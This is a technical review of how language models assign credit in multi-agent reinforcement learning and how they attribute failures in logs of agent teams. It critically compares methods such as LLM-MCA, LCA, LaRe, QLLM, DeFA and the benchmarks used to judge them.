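In level-based foraging, one of the test games, agents collect food from a grid. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. If an item needs two agents, the team is under-collaborating when only one goes to it and over-collaborating when three do. The researchers call the challenge of getting the right number of agents to commit to the same job the "agreement problem".

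The software collects a batch of trajectories and sends them to the model when the agents are about to update their policies. This avoids a separate query at every step and lets the model take into account what each action led to. The model returns a credit for every agent at every step, along with explanations. A parser finds the numbers by their format and normalises them, and each agent trains on its own credits.

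If rₖ is the team reward at step k, the team's real objective is to maximise the expected value of Σₖ rₖ. LLM-MCA replaces this with a surrogate objective, the expected value of

Σₖ Σᵢ cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is the credit that agent i receives at step k.

Nagpal and colleagues describe the critic as decomposing the environment reward, which suggests that the credits at each step add up to the team reward. However, neither the objective nor their description of the parser requires this. Such a requirement would also conflict with another purpose of the critic, rewarding progress before the team has earned anything. Suppose one agent walks towards some food while its partner wanders off. The team reward is 0, but the critic might give credits of 0.3 and −0.1. If the credits had to add up to 0, the critic could reward one agent only by penalising the other by the same amount. If they always added up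 to the team reward, the surrogate objective would also be identical to the real one.

LLM-MCA therefore adds new reward as well as dividing the existing reward. This does not hinder training as long as the credits stay aligned with the team's result, but the method does not guarantee that alignment, and the researchers did not test for it.

The critic often seemed to assign credit according to a plan for which agent should do what. Agents could not see this plan, and those that departed from it got much less credit. A second version, LLM-TACA, therefore tells the agents their tasks. During training, the language model can send each policy a short list of integers that represents its assignment. The policies have to work without these hints later, so the software gradually replaces more of them with zeros and increases dropout, which randomly switches off the neurons that receive them. By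 the end of training, each agent has to choose its task from its own observations.

### What the benchmark scores show

Nagpal and colleagues tested both versions on twelve tasks, with five training runs per task. The critic was Gemma-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The strongest baseline overall was MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO in which a central value network receives information from the whole team.

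The largest gains came in a simulated warehouse, where robots see only the squares around them and earn reward only for delivering a requested shelf. Over three warehouse tasks, LLM-MCA averaged 13.3 and LLM-TACA 24.1, compared with 1.8 for MAPPO and 0.2 for QMIX. Over seven foraging tasks, LLM-MCA averaged 0.93 and LLM-TACA 0.98, compared with 0.85 for MAPPO and 0.54 for QMIX. In Spaceworld, a game the researchers designed, two robots have to deliver mirror segments to a telescope without colliding. Both LLM methods scored the maximum of 10 in every run, while MAPPO averaged 6.

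The results were less clear in a matrix game that two agents play for 25 rounds. The best pair of actions earns 11 per round, for a maximum total of 275. The next best pair earns 7, and some mismatched pairs lose 30. LLM-MCA averaged 195 and LLM-TACA 210, while MAPPO and QMIX both averaged 175, the total for earning 7 every round. LLM-MCA's 95% confidence interval, about 162 to 229, overlaps with those of all the other methods. LLM-TACA's interval is above MAPPO's but overlaps with QMIX's.

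The warehouse results look less impressive compared with those from an earlier study of the same tasks. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) tested nine standard algorithms, including IPPO, in which every agent receives the full team reward and learns independently using PPO.

| Task | LLM-MCA | LLM-TACA | MAPPO, Nagpal and colleagues | MAPPO, Papoudakis and colleagues | IPPO, Papoudakis and colleagues |
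|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 16.4 | 33.7 | 2.1 | 49.4 | 31.8 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 13.5 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 10.1 | 17.1 | 1.4 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Foraging, average of 7 tasks | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Matrix game | 195 | 210 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

MAPPO scored almost the same in both studies on foraging and the matrix game. In the warehouse, its scores in the earlier study are 13 to 24 times as high, and they beat both LLM methods on all three tasks. Different training times could explain this. Papoudakis and colleagues trained MAPPO for 40 million steps in the warehouse and reported its best evaluation, while Nagpal and colleagues do not report how long they trained. If they stopped much earlier, their results may show that a language model speeds up learning, but not that it leads to a better team in the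 end.

A high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a critic divided the reward correctly, because agents can evidently do well when the reward isn't divided at all. IPPO doesn't divide the reward, yet it averaged 23.9 in the warehouse, about the same as LLM-TACA. In foraging, another method with independent agents and a shared reward averaged 0.96, which is between the scores of the two LLM methods.

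The critic probably helped the particular agents it trained. They used a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action. Q-learning works badly when rewards are as rare as they are in the warehouse. When Papoudakis and colleagues trained independent Q-learning agents there for 4 million steps, the average score was 0.4. In the matrix game, though, the same kind of agent averaged 195 without a language model, the same as LLM-MCA.

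Even where the critic helped, better attribution is only one possible reason. The prompt describes the task and its usual pitfalls, and Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that this gives their method an advantage over baselines that cannot use such knowledge. The critic also gives reward much more often than the environment does. The researchers did not test whether dividing the credit helped beyond these two advantages. A simple test would have been to give every agent the average of the critic's credits at each step, so that rewards stayed frequent and informed but were the same for all agents.

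They also did not compare the credits with a reference, although they could have obtained one from replays in the simulator. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) had already studied how to measure each agent's importance in the same foraging and warehouse games. LLM-MCA explains its credits in writing, which a value network cannot do, but an explanation may be plausible even when the credit is wrong.

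### Judging each agent from its own point of view

LCA, Lin and colleagues' method for teams, does not ask the language model for numerical scores. It extends the potential-difference reward, in which an agent's reward is the increase in a learned score from one state to the next. Ranking states for the team as a whole would work poorly, because one agent may make progress while another makes a mistake. It is then unclear whether the new state is better, and a single reward would mix the two agents' contributions.

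LCA asks about each agent separately. The software labels one agent "ego" and the others "teammate" in the description of the state. The language model then judges whether the ego agent's action was right for the team. If it was, the preference label favours the new state, and if not, the old one. A network learns a score σᵢ for agent i from these labels, and the agent's individual reward is

rᵢ = σᵢ(o′ᵢ) − σᵢ(oᵢ)

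where oᵢ and o′ᵢ are the descriptions before and after the action, from agent i's point of view. An agent that stays still gets 0. Agents with the same role can share a network.

If one agent walks to a switch while its partner walks away from one, the labels rank the new state above the old one for the first agent and below it for the partner. The first agent therefore receives a positive reward at the same moment that its partner receives a negative one.

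The prompt also has to tell the model what to assume about the teammates. In the Two-Switch task, two agents who cannot communicate must each press a different switch to unlock a door. If the model judged the ego agent by where its teammate seemed to be heading, the correct switch could change from step to step when the teammate was indecisive. If the teammate did nothing, the ego agent might learn to press both switches itself. The prompt therefore tells the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team.

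This makes LCA's credit unlike a difference reward, which depends on what the teammates actually did. LCA rewards actions that would be right in a team of competent agents. If two robots have to lift an object together, a robot that goes to the object can earn credit even if its partner never arrives. But if the partner has broken down, a robot that takes over the partner's job might lose credit.

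Even when the language model is told to assume good teammates, an agent's reward can still depend on what its teammates do. The description of the state includes them, so their movements can change the agent's score. In one episode that the researchers plotted, an agent lost reward at two steps when its teammate made important progress and it did nothing notable itself. They suggest that this discourages laziness.

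### Three tests of LCA

Besides Two-Switch, Lin and colleagues used a second grid world, Victim-Rubble, where one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble that may block the way. They also used Pistonball, where five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left. For each version of the method, they trained three policies with different random seeds. They took preference labels from three language models and, for comparison, from a rule they wrote by hand.

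| Source of labels, one per pair | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Best possible return | Best possible return | Best possible return |
| GPT-4o | Best possible return | Best possible return, slightly faster than the rule | Slower, with some useful policies |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Slower learning | Best possible return | Best possible return |
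| Llama 3.1 8B | No useful policy | Best possible return | Best possible return |

GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of Pistonball, while a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters did well. In Two-Switch, GPT-4o did better than the Llama model. A model's general ability therefore did not reliably predict how well it would label a particular task, although three training runs are too few to measure the differences precisely. All these models are now several generations old.

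The hand-written rule was also imperfect as a reference. In Victim-Rubble, it always favoured clearing the rubble that blocked a passage first, even when an agent came across other rubble on the way and could have saved time by clearing it then instead of returning later. This may be why GPT-4o's labels led to slightly faster learning than the rule's.

LCA learned faster and reached higher returns than MAPPO, QMIX and VDN trained on the team reward. In the two grid worlds, it also did better than MAPPO trained on the team reward plus a hand-written individual reward of 1 for whichever agent pressed a switch, reached the goal, cleared rubble or healed a victim.

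The hand-written rewards are a useful comparison because they credit the right agent for each event. This was evidently not enough on its own, since an agent still earned nothing while walking towards a switch. But no version split LCA's frequent rewards equally among all the agents, so, as with LLM-MCA, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from dividing the reward and how much from giving it more often.

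The comparison also covers only early training, about 250,000 steps in Two-Switch, 210,000 in Victim-Rubble and 18,000 in Pistonball. Lin and colleagues report that QMIX and VDN began to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, when LCA's training had already ended. The comparison supports the claim that LCA learns quickly, but it doesn't show which method would produce the best team after longer training.

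The researchers also gave the language model a lot of help. In the Victim-Rubble prompt, they explained that the healer should first go to victims it can already reach, and they marked the rubble that blocks the only passage to a room. The model still had to apply this advice to each situation, but it did not have to work out the strategy. Other parts of the prompt can come from the environment. If a task has no written instructions, descriptions of the states that earned team reward in a successful trajectory can serve as a list of key steps.

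### What happened when labels were wrong

Lin and colleagues tested how many mistakes LCA can tolerate by randomly reversing some of the labels from their hand-written rule, leaving 70% or 80% correct. They then compared training on one label per pair of states with training on four.

The extra labels helped in all three environments, most of all in Two-Switch. With one label per pair at 70% accuracy, the agents failed to learn. With four labels at the same accuracy, they learned some useful policies, and with four labels at 80% accuracy, the team reached the best possible return.

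As in the single-agent version of the method, errors that are independent of each other tend to cancel out. Four such labels give these results:

| Accuracy of each label | Correct majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 15% | 3% |

If each label is 70% accurate, a single label per pair points the agent in the wrong direction on 30% of pairs. With four labels per pair, this falls to about 8%, since a tie gives a reward close to 0 and so barely pushes the agent either way.

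The researchers made the errors independent by reversing labels at random, but a language model that misunderstands how a piston moves the ball may give the same wrong answer all four times.

A test with real labels gives some reason for optimism. In Two-Switch, agents trained on labels from the compressed Llama 70B model learned slowly with one query per pair but reached the best possible return with two, so at least some of the model's errors must have varied between queries. In Pistonball, agents already did well with one query from the same model, and a second made little difference. The researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-4o, whose difficulty with the physics seems more likely to be a consistent mistake.

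### Letting a network weigh the model's criteria

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. In its method, LaRe, GPT-4o writes code that measures several aspects of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns from the team's results how much each aspect is worth.

GPT-4o receives a description of the task and of each variable in the agent's observations. It writes five versions of the code and combines them into one. The software runs the combined code on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. In the six-agent version of a task called Cooperative Navigation, this step raised the share of functions that ran from 0% to 100%.

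Let φ(s, a) be the list of measurements for state s and action a, and let f be the network that turns them into a reward. The environment gives one reward R at the end of the episode. The network learns by minimising the average of

( R − Σₜ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)) )²

The rewards for each step must therefore add up to approximately the reward for the episode. LLM-MCA does not require this. If GPT-4o measures something irrelevant, the network can learn to ignore it.

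One of the printed functions shows why this is useful. It produces six measurements for a single simulated humanoid that has to stand up, including the torso's height, the force used at the joints, and a value meant to show how upright the torso is. The simulator represents orientation by four numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the code calculates uprightness by subtracting the sum of their absolute values from 1. The result is 0 when the robot is upright, but also when it is exactly upside down. This mistake would directly affect the agent's reward in a program with fixed weights, but LaRe's network can rely on the torso's height instead.

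However, rewards can add up to the right total and still be wrong for individual steps. *Latent Reward* gives the example of an agent that has to find a hidden button to open a door. A light switch is easier to reach, so early in training many successful attempts also include turning on the light. A network that sees all the variables may credit the light, and the agent then learns to turn it on. The network cannot make this mistake if the language model leaves the light out of its measurements. But if the model leaves out something that matters, the network cannot reward it. The paper's proof that LaRe learns rewards more efficiently then no longer applies, because it assumes that the measurements contain everything the reward depends on.

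### The one test of the division itself

The team experiments used two games, each with 6, 15 or 30 agents, and five training runs per method. In Cooperative Navigation, the agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Predator-Prey, they chase faster opponents around obstacles. LaRe outperformed every competing method, including STAS, which uses Shapley values to divide the reward. Agents trained with LaRe did about as well as agents given their true individual rewards at every step.

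One of the baselines, RD, learns rewards the same way as LaRe but from the raw observations, so the difference between their results shows what GPT-4o's measurements contributed. The researchers also had teams trained by the two methods play against each other in a competitive version of Predator-Prey. LaRe's predators scored 39.8 against RD's prey, while RD's predators scored 3.8 against LaRe's prey.

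Qu and colleagues also tested whether dividing the reward among the agents helps, an experiment missing from the studies of LLM-MCA and LCA. They averaged LaRe's rewards across the agents at each step, so that every agent received the same frequent reward. The agents then did significantly worse. Both versions used the same knowledge from the language model and gave rewards equally often, so this is good evidence that dividing the reward helped.

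However, these games are unusually well suited to dividing a team's reward. The researchers modified them so that each agent had its own true reward at every step, and the team's reward for the episode was the sum of these. Each agent therefore had a correct share, which would not be the case if, for example, two agents had to press separate switches to open a door.

The researchers also used the true individual rewards as a reference, but only to a limited extent for teams. In the six-agent version of Cooperative Navigation, the average correlation between one of GPT-4o's measurements and the true reward was 0.50, compared with 0.02 for a raw variable. In Predator-Prey, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.01. These correlations do not show how accurate the final shares were, because they were calculated for the measurements before the network combined them. The paper reports the error in the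 final rewards only for two single-robot tasks. For a simulated running robot, the average error was 0.7 with LaRe and 9.6 with RD.

GPT-4o's training data might have included these games, so the researchers invented a new one. Three agents had to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again did better than the baselines and about as well as agents with the true rewards.

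The researchers also tested LaRe on three combat scenarios from StarCraft II, but here it gave the whole team one reward per step and left the division among agents to QMIX. It outperformed the other methods of spreading the reward over time. But in a scenario with several types of unit, it did noticeably worse than QMIX with the game's own dense reward. They think this was probably because LaRe could not reward the different units separately.

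Letting the network choose the weights seems to have helped, since the agents did consistently worse when GPT-4o wrote the complete reward function instead. The GPT-4o version was inspired by Eureka, whose full method tests many reward functions by training agents on them.

### Writing the function that combines agents' values

The method in *QLLM* leaves the team reward as it is. The language model instead writes a replacement for QMIX's mixing network, which combines the agents' separate values into a value for the team:

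Q_team = w₁(s)Q₁ + w₂(s)Q₂ + … + wₙ(s)Qₙ + b(s)

The model writes code that calculates the weights wᵢ and the constant b from the state s. This code stays fixed while the agents' value networks learn from the team reward. The weights determine how strongly each network responds to an error in the team's value. If two agents have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a correction to the team's value affects the first agent's estimate four times as strongly as the second's.

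A mistake in this code affects the agents less directly than a mistake in a reward, because they still learn to predict the real team reward, though they may do so badly. A negative weight would be especially harmful, because an agent that chose its highest-valued action would lower the team's value. The paper doesn't restrict the sign of the weights, although its printed example produces only positive ones.

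The formula is also more limited than the one it replaces. In any one state, it is just a weighted sum of the agents' values with fixed weights, though the weights can vary in complicated ways with the state. VDN has the same limitation, but QMIX does not. The paper nevertheless presents the formula as a way to model complex interactions between agents' values. It justifies the formula with an approximation that holds near the team's best joint action and treats actions as continuous. In the tests, however, agents choose from a list of separate actions, and they also need reasonable estimates for combinations that are far from the best.

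One language model writes three candidates for the code and corrects any that fail to run. A second model, the evaluator, reads them and chooses the best, and the process repeats for three rounds. No agent trains on a candidate before the choice, so the search takes much less computation than Eureka's, but the evaluator has no evidence of how well each candidate works.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 for most of their experiments and compared the method with QMIX, COMA and five other algorithms. They tested it on foraging, simulated football, games with moving particles and two difficult StarCraft scenarios, usually with five training runs. It outperformed the baselines in foraging, football and StarCraft. In one particle game, it still did well with 15 and 25 agents, while the other methods got much worse. Without the evaluator, it was only slightly better than QMIX in StarCraft. Across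 nine tasks, the method had 14% to 37% fewer trainable parameters than the average of four baselines. Two million training steps in StarCraft took about 5.4 hours, compared with 9 for QMIX. Each round of code generation took around 15 minutes.

People again supplied some of the knowledge. For one StarCraft scenario, they wrote in the prompt that the team's long-range units should attack while staying out of the enemy's reach, and that units doing so should receive higher weights. QMIX did not have this advice.

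The paper prints the complete function for one football task to show that people can understand how it assigns credit. The function is meant to give most of the weight to the player with the ball when that player is close enough to the opponents' goal, but it appears to misidentify who has the ball. According to the task prompt, the state contains three numbers for possession. The first is 1 if nobody has the ball, the second is 1 if the agents' team has it, and the third is 1 if the opponents have it. The function treats the agents' team as having the ball when the first number is the largest. It also identifies the ball carrier from variables that the prompt describes as invalid.

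By this reading, when the agents' team has the ball, the function behaves as if it did not and gives slightly more weight to players near the ball. Suppose two of the carrier's teammates are 0.2 units from the ball and a third is 1 unit away. The weights are then about 30% for the carrier, 26% for each of the two nearer teammates and 18% for the third, which is close to an equal division. If the function had worked as intended and the carrier were 0.3 units from the goal, the carrier would have received more than 99% of the weight, leaving almost nothing for teammates who had moved into position for a pass.

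If the agents trained with the printed version of the credit function, they outperformed the baselines even though it did not correctly distinguish a loose ball from possession. The mistake may have helped by giving the other players more to learn from. Neither the evaluator model nor the learning curves revealed the mistake, but a reader can find it by comparing a few lines of the code with the prompt.

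## Can a model tell which language-model agent, and which step, caused a failure?

When a team consists of language-model agents, the log of a run is a long conversation in which they plan, search, write code and check one another's work. A critic has to interpret this log to divide credit among the agents. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on failed runs, in a task called failure attribution, which involves identifying from the log the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. On naturally occurring failures, the best methods of 2026 identify the right agent about 70% of the time and the exact step about half the time, and they do worse on long logs.

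### Why a conversation is hard to judge

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another misread it at step 16 and left out the tenth film. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The failure became visible only at the end, and in a longer run the error may occur dozens of steps before the wrong answer.

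Agents also pass on and correct one another's mistakes, so *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent that misreads a correct source from one that accurately repeats a wrong one. A critic that penalised every false statement would penalise both equally. It would also penalise an error that a teammate later corrected, even if it did no lasting harm.

Finally, more than one change could have made the run succeed. The team would also have given the right answer if an agent at step 17 had checked the list against the table. Benchmarks have different rules for assigning blame in such cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and blames the earliest such error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the blame later if a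 teammate had the job of catching the error and missed it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier approves it two steps later, the first rule blames the agent that invented the fact, and the second blames the verifier.

### The benchmark and the ways of prompting

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The definition of these labels depends on what a correction would have changed, but the experts judged this from the logs. The best prompting method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

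The study compared three ways of prompting. In "all-at-once" prompting, the model receives the whole log and identifies the agent and the step. In "step-by-step" prompting, it receives the log one step at a time and judges whether the error has occurred yet. In "binary search" prompting, it judges which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half. The researchers also tried a hybrid that identifies the agent from the whole log and then searches only that agent's steps.

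Deng and colleagues repeated the three basic methods with newer models. These are their results on all 184 logs with GLM-5.2, along with those of their own method:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

Reading the whole log helps a model identify the agent, but a narrower search is more helpful for finding the step. With the all-at-once prompt, the model often picks a step one away from the labelled error. It may be choosing a neighbouring message or miscounting the steps, and we can't tell which from these scores.

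DeFA first has the model identify which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In a final prompt, the model judges, without replaying the run, whether a correct alternative was available at each step and whether that alternative would have prevented the failure.

More capable models help too, even with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the automatically generated teams' logs, which average 9 steps, and in 36% of the hand-built systems' logs, which average 29. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and 36%, and named the right agent in 82% of the longer logs. The percentages imply that there were only 28 longer logs,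 so each one changes a score by 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that a model's internal activations contain more information about the failing step than its answers show. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the step from these activations. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best prompt found 14% of the failing steps in the shorter logs and the probe found 48%. An intervention that strengthened the link between the model's attention and its answer raised the model's own score to 30%. However, only the probes learned from labelled failures, so part of the gap may come from patterns in the labels.

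### How good are the labels?

A judge cannot reliably find an error if the log omits what the agents were responding to. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their full inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of its failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with the inputs included. A judge agent that could search these logs found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. In both tests it had the correct answer to the team's task. Without that answer, its accuracy on the full logs fell to 26%.

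Experts also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another accepts starting with code.

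Expert disagreement limits how high a model can score on attribution, but much of the earlier weakness came from how researchers used the models. With the same model and the same labels, DeFA found almost three times as many steps as the all-at-once prompt. In and colleagues conclude that models only seemed poor at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer, but this result shows that cannot be the whole explanation. For training, the share of experts who blame a step might be a better target than a single step, because it gives partial blame to debatable steps.

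### Higher scores on injected failures

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids most of this ambiguity by creating its failures deliberately. Its software takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the agents continue. It keeps the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

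Scores on injected failures are usually much higher. The table shows exact-step accuracy, with the benchmark in brackets where a row compares two.

| Method | Natural failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% (Who&When) | 80.3% (300 logs from Who&When Pro) |
| BLADE, on the Magentic-One system | 31.0% (Who&When) | 80.9% (Who&When Pro) |
| RecordRoute, trained on each benchmark's labels | 27.1% (TraceElephant) | 90.9% (Who&When Pro) |
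| Word-based classifier, on AFTraj | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1, on AFTraj | 54.5% | 48.1% |

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks steps by their words and fragments of words. It was the most accurate method tested on TraceElephant, at only 27.1%. The BLADE comparison uses the same agent system in both columns, but the logs differ in length. On injected failures with more than seven agent steps, BLADE's accuracy fell to 56%, so length explains some of the gap between the columns.

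Another reason is that injecting an error leaves traces in the log. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 logs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent in the benchmark. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was almost always right. Small language models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points.

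The two AFTraj rows come from the same audit. The classifier reads only the current step, so it cannot check a claim against earlier steps. It still beat GPT-4.1 on injected failures, but it did much worse than GPT-4.1 on natural ones. The two kinds of failure also came from different types of task, which may partly explain the reversal. Still, a critic trained on injected failures could get a near-perfect test score and then misjudge the agents' own mistakes.

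### Turning judgements into training

A training method does not have to identify a single agent or step as the cause of a failure. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, introduced MAPPA, in which an AI evaluator rewards every action of every agent. If three agents act four times each, one run yields twelve rewards instead of one. The method does not require known correct answers, and it uses the rewards to fine-tune the agents' weights.

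MAPPA raised accuracy on unseen problems from two mathematics contests, by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points on AIME and 7.8 to 17.2 on AMC. In data analysis, where the agents use tools, it raised the success rate by 16.7 points. These gains show that the rewards were useful, but not that each action received the right credit. As with LLM-MCA, frequent feedback from a knowledgeable model could help even if credit were divided only roughly among the agents.

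*LangMARL*, whose central critic assigns credit in words, uses three more prompts to turn that credit into new instructions for the agents:

1. One prompt turns the critic's description of an agent's part in a run into a suggested change to that agent's instructions.
2. Another combines the suggestions from several runs, keeping those that recur and resolving conflicts.
3. A final prompt rewrites the instructions.

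In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, the critic might write that one cook blocked the route to the stove. That cook could learn from a number only that something had gone wrong.

After five rounds, the method scored higher than seven other ways of writing or revising prompts on every task reported. Its lead over the best competitor was small in question answering (60.2 against 59.1) and between 5% and 13% in the five Overcooked kitchens. In Pistonball, its lead grew from 3.7 points with 10 pistons to 8.6 with 20. This is consistent with individual credit mattering more in larger teams, but the competing methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of individual credit.

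Other methods calculate credit from the results of runs instead of asking a model to judge. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains a main agent and the sub-agents it calls to run searches, with different language models for the two roles. Its method, M-GRPO, extends GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The agents attempt each query eight times. One server updates the main agent and writes its rewards to a shared database. A second server uses those rewards to calculate the sub-agents' rewards, then updates the sub-agents separately.

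This separation gives each role its own training signal, but repeated runs differ in many ways. If a sub-agent searches well but the main agent then ruins the run, comparing runs may still penalize the search. More attempts help average out these errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classes M-GRPO among the most flexible methods for training a team and among the hardest to build. Training only the coordinating agent takes fewer resources, but the sub-agents then don't improve.

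A trained value network can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* compares CoLLM-CC, which has one central value network for the team, with CoLLM-DC, which has separate ones, and with Monte Carlo methods, which learn directly from the returns of complete runs. In writing, coding and games, all three performed about equally well when tasks were short and rewards frequent. On long tasks or with sparse rewards, Monte Carlo methods needed many more samples and CoLLM-DC had trouble converging. The central network therefore helps most on long tasks, where log reading is also least accurate. Unlike a language model that reads logs, it has to learn from rewards before its estimates are useful.

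### Reading the log or replaying the run

Reading logs is very cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's model calls cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 logs in their tests. Replay takes far more computation. Testing every step of a 64-turn run, with one alternative action per step and eight continuations per alternative, takes 512 continuations. These average about half a run in length, so they add up to about 256 full runs, not counting any reruns with the original actions.

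Even then, the estimates are noisy. If each version of a step succeeds about half the time, eight continuations per version give a difference in success rate with a standard error of 0.25. Eight continuations are therefore enough to detect a disastrous step but not a small contribution.

Replay can nevertheless show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves in the survey of credit assignment that logs alone may not reveal even this. Suppose an agent uses tool A in half its runs and tool B in the rest, for reasons the log does not record, and always succeeds. Perhaps A would have worked in every run, while B works only in the runs where the agent chose it. Always using A would then give a success rate 1/2 higher than always using B. If the tools' roles are reversed, it would be 1/2 lower. The logs are identical in both cases, but running the other tool from the same starting states would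 distinguish them.

Such a test works only if the software restores the situation properly. Correcting a message in the log does not bring back a file that an agent deleted because of that message. Restoration can also fail less obviously. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states partway through tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program choosing the actions. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

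The snapshots had omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined the tool failures. Once the researchers saved it, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies with one another would also have missed it. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect language-model agents.

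A system can also read the log to choose which steps to replay, as PROVER does when its judge selects a stretch of a run to test. Chen and colleagues tried this on TraceElephant, where an agent proposed suspicious steps from the log and then reran the team from those points. Accuracy in identifying the exact step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about seven more correct answers across 220 failures. Replay could test only the steps that the agent had proposed. The score also measured agreement with the experts' labels, so a replay that correctly contradicted an expert would have counted as wrong.

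*AgenTracer* labels failed runs through counterfactual replay and deliberate fault injection, then uses the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads logs. Because the replay is done before training, the model can judge a new run without replaying it. On Who&When, it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%. Its accuracy depends on how closely the failures in its training data resemble those of the agents it will judge.

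## How accurate are the judgements when they are checked?

Most training only requires the judge to decide whether a run succeeded, which is easier than identifying the step that caused a failure. Researchers can check these verdicts before any training by comparing them with human labels. On runs in which an agent operates a computer, the best judges of 2026 agree with people about 90% of the time. Even at that level of agreement, a "success" verdict can be unreliable if the agent rarely succeeds.

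### What one accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the trusted labels. Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, adds the corresponding measures for failures. Negative predictive value is the share of rejected runs that really failed, and specificity is the share of failed runs that the judge rejects.

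If a judge correctly labels 90% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones, its accuracy is 90% for any agent, but its precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. The table shows this for 1,000 runs.

| Runs that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |
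| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 99.8% |

If the agent succeeds in only 20 runs, about five of every six rewards go to failed runs. A judge that rejected every run would be 98% accurate on the same runs but useless for training.

If the judge gives a score or a probability, researchers can also test whether it ranks better runs above worse ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off for accepting a run, so a judge that ranks runs well can have a high AUROC even if it accepts too many or too few of them.

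Testing repeatability requires no labels. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) presented each pair of answers to the judges in both orders. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 29% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed 2.6%. GPT-5.6 changed 9.7% without written reasoning and 1.4% with it.

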